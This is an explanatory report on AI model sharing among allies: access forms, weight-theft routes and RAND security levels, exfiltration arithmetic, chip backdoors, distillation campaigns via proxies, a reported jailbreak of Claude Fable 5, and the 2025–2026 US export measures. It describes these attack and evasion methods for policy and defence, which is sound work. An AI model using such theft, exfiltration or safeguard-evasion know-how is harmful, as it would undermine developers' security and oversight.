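# Sharing AI models securely among allies and protecting the AI hardware supply chain

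## What it means to share an AI model, and the hardware it runs on

Allies share an AI model when one country, or a company based there, lets a friendly government use it, test it, host it or help build it. Governments care about this because the strongest systems, called frontier models, come from a handful of companies, most of them American, and are useful to armies and intelligence services as well as businesses. A partner with too little access gains nothing, but too much access may let a rival state obtain the model permanently. Hardware matters too, because these models run on specialised chips that few firms can make and buyers can barely inspect.

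### Weights, training and inference

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Developers find the weights through training. They start with more or less random values, run a huge body of text through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process until the predictions are good. Running the finished model is called inference. Chips use the weights to do arithmetic on a question and produce an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

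The two steps differ enormously in cost. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent per thousand tokens of inference. These figures are old, but they show how much expense someone who obtains the weights can avoid. A thief still needs chips to run the model and needs to know its architecture (the layout into which the weights fit), though RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

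### Ways of sharing, from least to most given up

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines, and the ally sends questions over a network and gets answers back. The provider can log every query and close the account in seconds. The ally has to trust the provider a good deal, since it cannot see what data went into the model or what the provider recently changed. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, found that 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. Only 18 people answered the survey, so the figure is weak evidence, but the true share is probably not low.

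Testers usually need more than this. A government laboratory that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to test it with its safety refusals switched off. The laboratory may also want to see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, or to retrain the model slightly. A provider can allow all of this over the same network connection without handing over the file.

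An installed copy puts the model's weights on the recipient's own computers, which a ministry needs if its network has no link to the internet. The provider can encrypt the copy so that only approved chips can unlock it. This relies on confidential computing, which uses hardware that should stop a machine's owner from reading what runs on it. The provider then keeps some control, because it can decline to issue the next key. It has no control over an unencrypted copy, so the recipient can read and duplicate the weights and train the model to stop refusing requests, and the provider would probably never know.

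In joint development, the partners train a model together, so each partner's engineers learn the methods as well as getting the finished model. RAND has since extended its work on weights to these methods, which it calls "algorithmic insights". Its researchers point out that a company can lock weights in one guarded place, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Open release is the broadest form of sharing, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

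| Form of sharing | Can the provider withdraw it? | What can the recipient inspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, at once | Its own questions and the answers |
| Deeper access for testers | Yes, though testers keep what they have learned | Whatever the provider agrees to: the model without refusals, token probabilities, limited retraining |
| Encrypted installed copy | Yes, by refusing keys, for as long as the hardware protection holds | The servers and the traffic, but not the weights |
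| Plain installed copy | Only by asking the recipient to delete it | The weights, in full |
| Joint development | It can stop future work; it cannot recall know-how | Weights, code, data and methods, within the agreement |
| Open release | No | The weights, for everybody; often not the training data or full code |

This ranking of sharing arrangements does not always hold. A joint-development partner sees more of a model than the public sees of an openly released one, because open releases often leave out the data and code. A plain copy in an ally's well-guarded facility may also be safer than a model hosted by a careless provider.

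The off switch reassures the provider, but it also means that someone in another country can end a defence ministry's access at any time. Much of the demand for installed copies comes from this concern, and security arguments for hosted access do not address it.

### Theft, misuse and distillation

Someone can steal a model's weights by copying the file. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared on public websites after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In 2024, RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking beyond recovery.

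Authorised users can misuse a model without breaking in. A contractor with a valid login might ask for help with an attack that the provider forbids, or an ally might use the model for a purpose outside the agreement. If the provider hosts the model, it may spot this in its logs. Once the weights are elsewhere, the provider has only the contract to rely on, and such contracts are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

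Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distiller sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The result is an imitation that is better in some subjects than in others. Distillation requires only ordinary paid access, not the stronger model's weights. Hosted access therefore gives little protection against it, although it is the safest form of sharing against theft of the weights.

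In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese firms of systematically distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the firms had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, over millions of exchanges and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some requests went directly to the American companies. Others went through cloud providers, resellers whose systems automatically obscure who the user is, or a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that get round the ban on Chinese customers. Developers shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk. When a provider blocked one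 route, software switched the traffic to another.

Middlemen are an uncomfortable issue for allies because such requests could come from a cloud company or reseller in a friendly country. The agencies want allied nations to join the information-sharing that would expose them. They also advise American developers to watch for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An honest ally wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

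China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies, including American ones, according to the Associated Press (2026). The ministry had earlier claimed that many US companies distil Chinese models. The American agencies accept that the technique is legitimate and useful, but they object to the scale of its use, the evasion of geographic blocks and the breach of the providers' terms.

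The agencies also call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy, which is harder to accept as stated. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) and found the use of American outputs growing more sophisticated. One US official told its reporters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. That may be loose drafting, but it suggests the lists are less exact than they look.

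The dispute over how much of the Chinese firms' progress came from distillation matters less for sharing models among allies than for trade policy. Even if distillation explains only a modest part of that progress, some capability leaks through a model's answers, and securing the weights won't prevent this.

### Security levels and classes of attacker

Theft is the one danger with a common scale for assessing it. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level to match each. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

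| Level | Attackers whom it should stop | Examples | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Individual hackers for profit | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year | 4 |
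| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | The handful of operations those states care about most | 8 |

The team also listed 38 routes by which an attacker could gain access to model weights, in nine groups. Some are common in computer crime, such as exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords. Others include bribery, extortion, sending a spy to apply for a job, eavesdropping on a machine's electromagnetic leakage and military takeover of the building. Most have precedents. Eight of the routes are likely infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only against criminals may have no defence against them.

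Strength against one route does not make up for weakness against another. One of the 38 routes is the existence of additional, less secure copies, which matters for allies because a provider can bring its own data centre up to SL4 and still lose the weights from a partner's site at SL2. Host governments should also expect to hear RAND's caution that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against companies on their own soil.

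Both the levels and the feasibility scores are expert judgement, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the top levels, some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The scores also reflect conditions in 2024. Sella Nevo, who led that work, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach the highest level, partly because AI models are making weaker attackers more capable. If he is right, a defence built against OC3 attackers in 2024 now also has to stop some who were in OC2 at the time.

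In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began in March 2025 and includes engineers from the AI companies, is trying to make it possible. In its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) replace RAND's broad list with building plans. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. As a defence, they propose an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, containing sealed "Weight Enclaves" that run only code the operator has tested and signed. Each enclave sits in one building, and large transfers between enclaves are carried by hand on encrypted disks.

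The group wants developers to be able to reach this standard by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. But today's accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic, fall short of the draft's requirements, and commercial makers don't design against physical attack. The group is also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. An ally that wanted its own copy of a model at this level of security would need an enclave, guards and vetted staff.

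*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examines seven American regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and outlines three compliance models for AI. Congress could impose standards on developers of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties. The government could make security a condition of selling to federal agencies. Or the industry could certify itself. A fourth option is self-regulation with government help. The study rates the statutory model highest for security and likely compliance but worst for the burden on companies, and it rates self-regulation the opposite way. All four options are designed for American developers, and none would by itself bind a foreign ministry that holds a copy of the weights.

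Developers have said far less about which level they meet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common element of twelve companies' policies, but these policies are commitments about the future. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is unusually specific, but it gives recommended minimums rather than the level Google has attained. For models that could seriously assist weapons development or cyberattacks, Google recommends "2+", meaning SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for those that could fully automate it. The framework adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's concrete measures.

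Two things in Google's scheme should worry a partner government. Google accepts that states might want a model with strong hacking skills, yet holds that the harm to innovation makes security above level 2+ hard to justify, even though such models are among those allied agencies will most want to borrow. Google also allows itself to treat its security as adequate when it matches what others apply to similar models. If every company reasons this way, security will settle at the level of the least careful company. A government that wants to know how well a company protects its weights today will have to ask and check privately.

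### How long it takes to copy a model

A simple calculation explains why the SL5 draft puts so much weight on outgoing data. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so that the file is 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. The time to copy it is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

- at 10 gigabits a second (1.25 × 10⁹ bytes a second), 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes;
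- at 1 megabyte a second (10⁶ bytes a second), 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days.

A theft of the weights that takes twelve days gives a security team a fair chance to notice, while one that takes thirteen minutes leaves it little time. The defender can slow the theft further by capping outbound data at about 32 kilobytes a second, which would stretch it to a year. Because text is tiny compared with weights, that cap would still let out some 8,000 tokens a second at roughly four bytes a token, enough to serve 160 people at once at 50 tokens a second each.

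Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to physically limit how fast data can leave an enclave, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit. The limit slows theft even if nobody detects it. It has to cover the combined flow through all exits, and it depends on the model being far larger than the outputs people need from it. A thief who compresses the weights from one byte to half a byte each halves the time needed to steal them.

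The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The answer seems to depend on scale. A cap that 160 analysts would hardly notice would be unworkable for a public service with millions of users, so caps suit a closed allied installation better than a commercial one. They also don't prevent distillation, since a billion tokens of answers would still get out in about a day and a half under the year-long cap above. Nor do they help if the recipient owns the building and can remove the disks.

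### The hardware chain and its two dangers

All of these defences ultimately depend on hardware, which passes through several companies before it reaches the ally. A design company such as Nvidia draws the circuits of an accelerator. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits on silicon. The best-known foundry company is Taiwan's TSMC. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the accelerator data fast enough to keep it busy. A plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. A server maker mounts several of these units on a board with ordinary processors, network links and a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can control the server even when the main system is off. Finally, an operator installs the servers in a data centre, which supplies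 power, cooling and guards.

One risk is that someone could tamper with the hardware before it reaches its owner, so that it passes its tests but also does something the owner did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. Encrypted copies and data caps therefore protect a model only if the factory that made the chip is secure.

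Hardware that nobody has tampered with may still fail to arrive because of an export ban, a blockade, an earthquake or a full order book. Ordinary crime can also disrupt supply. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre cite the ransomware that hit TSMC in 2018 through an outside supplier, and ransomware locks up machines rather than changing chip designs. An ally without accelerators cannot host a model itself, so it has to go back to hosted access on whatever terms the provider offers.

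Guarding against tampered hardware can conflict with guarding against shortages. RAND's SL5 measures restrict hardware to what an organisation makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source, and having fewer suppliers makes a shortage more likely and more harmful. Having more suppliers eases the shortage but adds factories that someone has to check. Variety can sometimes help against tampering too. The SL5 draft calls for two network encryptors from different makers, one behind the other, so that an attacker has to compromise both. That works for network encryptors, but it is hard to see how it would work for an accelerator, because data has to be readable inside the chip during computation.

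## US export law on AI models: the 2025 weights rule and the 2026 order to Anthropic

An ally with enough chips and a well-guarded building still depends on American law, because the US government can forbid American developers to share their models. It has tried this twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a general rule that restricted copies of model weights but not hosted access. The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, restricting hosted access, which the industry had long treated as outside export law. Within hours, two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide.

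### The weights rule of January 2025

American export law first covered AI weights in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS licenses exports of civilian goods and know-how with possible military uses. It explained in the preamble that advanced models could help untrained people make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from models in the hands of vetted organisations. Much of the framework concerns chips, but it also added the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) to the list of controlled items, as entry 4E091.

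A model fell under 4E091 if its training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with one trillion weights, all used for every token, therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (10²⁶ ÷ 6 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³). Ten thousand accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. A threshold based on operations is attractive because a developer can calculate the total before the model is finished.

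BIS also allowed the computation threshold to rise as published models improved. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that the rule never covered published weights. The rule also exempted a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model on common benchmarks, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equally capable one. But a company would have had to estimate how much computation it takes to reproduce another developer's model, which is partly guesswork, and BIS offered to settle doubtful cases on request.

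BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. An organisation headquartered in one of them could receive weights without a licence if it stored them securely. It could also keep them in a third country, except Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. BIS would review licence applications for recipients headquartered anywhere else with a presumption of denial.

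The rule treated recipients according to where they were headquartered, which had odd results for alliances. A British company could have kept a model's weights in Warsaw, but BIS would have applied a presumption of denial if the Polish defence ministry had sought the same weights there. The rule favoured only 13 of NATO's 32 members, including the United States, and only 10 of the European Union's 27. Poland, Turkey and the Baltic states were not among the favoured countries.

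The control also covered models that companies trained abroad on controlled American chips, and it continued to apply to weights after retraining or compression. It was less strict about staff, allowing permanent employees of American and partner-country organisations to work with the weights whatever their nationality.

### Security conditions for weights abroad

A partner's data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Its server areas could have no windows, and it needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to vet staff and turn away anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed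 country.

Another condition resembled the SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data but was much looser. For every connection through which someone might reach the weights, the operator had to work out how much data the connection needed to send and limit it to that rate. If the weights could still leak out within six months at that rate, the connection could offer only a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface. For a 1-terabyte model, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, or some 16,000 tokens of text per second. Any commercial service of reasonable size would exceed this, so the narrow interface would have been the norm.

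These are sensible precautions against criminals and insiders. They fall well short of what Thiergart and colleagues want against the most capable states, because the rule did not require an air gap and relied on ordinary commercial hardware.

BIS barely restricted hosted access. Data-centre operators approved under the rule could sell the use of models over a network, and BIS promised not to restrict these sales unless it placed equal restrictions on computing inside the United States. An ally outside the 18 could therefore use the best American models over a network, but could not hold their weights.

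No company ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet its security conditions, but on 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Lawyers still described the rule's status differently a year later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mentions only a policy of non-enforcement.

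### Testing the threshold against the models of 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models would have fallen below the 2025 rule's threshold, so Anthropic could have put their weights in a Polish ministry, or in many countries less friendly to the US, without a BIS licence under 4E091.

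In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the later stages of training and worried about how this affects agreements that rely on counting computation. Another user replied that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, the rule would have covered the two models that alarmed the government in June 2026 and missed most of the rest.

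A fixed computation threshold becomes a poorer measure of a model's capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ by December 2026, a thirtieth as many.

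Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ since June, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He was talking about domestic regulation of large developers, but the same arithmetic applies to exports. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, so the proposal is not obviously self-serving. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would offset the tenfold cut in about 15 months.

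The quality of a model's first stage of training also doesn't determine how capable it ends up. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage. After reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving tasks, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as what they cost to train. Capability is harder to write into a rule, because someone has to run the tests and decide which results are dangerous.

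### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, including for hacking. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a limited group of users. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

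According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to officials. One official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats the remark.

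At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic had 90 minutes to react, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

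Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, because a login or billing address doesn't show citizenship and many customers reached the models through other companies' software. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. He had concluded that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered the partners listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable. Access was therefore restored first to the version with fewer safeguards, which suggests that Commerce had decided to rely on knowing who the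 users were.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the 26 June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but Lutnick did not elaborate on that commitment.

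### The legal tools

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter. BIS normally controls an item by publishing an entry in its list, but this kind of letter lets it tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that a certain transaction now needs a licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese customers, and they often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June letter was broader than earlier ones, covering every foreigner rather than a few suspect buyers.

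It reached foreigners inside the United States through the doctrine of deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco open a file of controlled weights, for example, counts as an export to Canada. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

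Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, a regulation at 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

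### The security case

The government never published its evidence. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, officials believed that the jailbreak gave access to Fable's full hacking abilities, including finding unreported flaws and writing working code to exploit them. If they were right, the government had reason to act quickly, because closing an attacker's account doesn't take back an exploit the attacker has already received. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing use by foreign intelligence services.

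Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes nearly all of this. It says that in the demonstration the company saw, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. According to the statement, the government had offered only verbal evidence.

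Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, and it conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its strongest argument is that if one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, no company could keep a frontier model on the market, because every safeguard in use has such gaps.

The letter also fits the stated danger poorly, because it did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, offers a plausible explanation: officials wanted to stop an unsafe release, and the only legal tool available was export control, which restricts access by foreigners. Some observers instead suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security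 noted that Commerce could end such speculation by explaining its reasons.

### Is hosted access an export?

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that a Fable user receives neither, since the user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also advised that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

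Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

The government's best reply is that if someone can rebuild much of a model from its answers, a process called distillation, then giving answers begins to look like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A determined programmer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that computers run, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The mere possibility of laborious extraction has never been enough to trigger the rule.

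That comparison was easier to defend in June than it is now, because in September the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation of American models as already happening on an industrial scale. But distillation takes a great many questions, so the argument could at most support limits on volume or on suspicious accounts. It is a much weaker reason to forbid a Norwegian hospital to ask one question.

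In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. He has also raised another theory, that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem over "release", because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter was about the models themselves and named no such items, and most of Fable's answers would not qualify.

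Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software that its owner has made widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic, which had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic gave the public access to Fable, not the software itself, and it would be awkward for the company to argue both that users receive no software and that the software is public. The government has the reverse problem, because if letting someone use Fable releases the model to them, Anthropic had already released it to a large part of the public before the letter arrived. Mythos would have a much weaker claim to the exception because its circulation was limited.

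The military-intelligence provision seems to be the weakest part of the order. It covers named countries and particular kinds of user, but Commerce relied on it to restrict Danes, Japanese and Canadians as well. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for applying it so broadly.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left a court little reason to rule on it. BIS has not renounced its reading of the law, so it could use the same letter again.

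### How the order affected allies

The shutdown came as leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, were about to meet in Evian, France, where Lutnick was accompanying President Trump. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, describes it as sending ripples around the world. The letter made no distinction between G7 members and other countries. For a French ministry to regain access to Mythos, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence, as it would for a buyer in a hostile country.

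The order most directly hurt people who defend computer networks. Axios reported that allies' cyber capabilities were "stunted by the loss" of the two models. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, complained that an order designed to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who prevent them, and had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but three days after the launch the British government could not use the model.

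Many Europeans took the episode as proof that Washington can cut off their computing and is willing to do so. IAPP's analysis disputes the motive, because the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France, Britain or Japan. That is a fair answer for the first two weeks. It is less convincing for 26 June, when American organisations regained access to Mythos and allied governments, going by the public description of the list, did not. The gap lasted only four days, but it showed that Washington put American organisations ahead of allied governments.

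Both models were available again by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara in early July, but the allies still had no published terms that guaranteed them continued access. Turkey, the host, was not among the 18 partners listed in 2025 and, as far as is publicly known, was not on the list of trusted partners in June either.

### What replaced the order

Little information about the later arrangements is public. On 2 June, a week before Fable's release, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice. This is plausible because a company that has seen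 a competitor lose two products in one evening will probably not treat a request from Commerce as optional.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step toward a "repeatable process for future model releases". In early November, the administration was still declining to say how that process works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

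An allied government therefore can't look up how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, whether a foreign ministry can be one, or what happens if testers find a problem on day 29. The launch date of the next frontier model now depends partly on private talks between its developer and the US government.

### A general rule or a letter

The two instruments fail in almost opposite ways.

| | Weights rule, 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 |
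|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Published text, list of countries, invitation to comment | Private letter, no stated reason, no stated way out |
| Speed | 122 days until companies had to comply, a year for the security conditions | Effective the same evening, withdrawn after 18 days |
| Precision about models | Computation threshold that would have missed most Claude models of 2026 | Two models, by name |
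| Precision about people | Separate treatment for 18 partners, embargoed countries and the rest; permanent staff exempt | Every foreign national, and in practice every user |
| Hosted access | Left alone | Restricted |

The Export Control Reform Act calls for export rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". The 2025 rule largely met the first two criteria, while the 2026 letter met only the third. The letter was quick partly because it skipped steps. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the rule as the product of a broad interagency process. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no such review had preceded the letter and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. Members of Congress had already asked Lutnick on 18 June, in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), what this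 new use of export law meant for the rest of the industry.

The letter was precise about which models it covered, but this helped less than it might seem because Anthropic couldn't apply an order about nationality precisely. A provider that had already verified its government customers could have kept their access and cut off unknown users. The exemption of 26 June worked roughly like this, and Commerce could have started with that approach. For future cases, Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category in the BIS control list for items the agency wants to control quickly. BIS could publish an entry there stating which technical abilities cause concern, so that every developer would know what is controlled. That would be slower than a letter but much faster than the 2025 rule, and an entry based on abilities wouldn't become outdated as quickly as one based on computation.

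The two episodes support different choices for an ally deciding between hosted access and an installed copy. Under the 2025 rule, hosted access was the easy option, and most countries could not get the weights. In June 2026, hosted access ended in one evening. An unencrypted copy on an ally's own machines would have kept running through those 18 days, whether or not that was legal, and an encrypted copy would have run until it needed its next key.

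## British testing of unreleased American models

The British government's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, helped test Fable before the June order cut it off. The institute examines American models early so that ministers know what the models can do before criminals and hostile states find out. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, but it reportedly dropped the request in October.

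### How the institute gets its models

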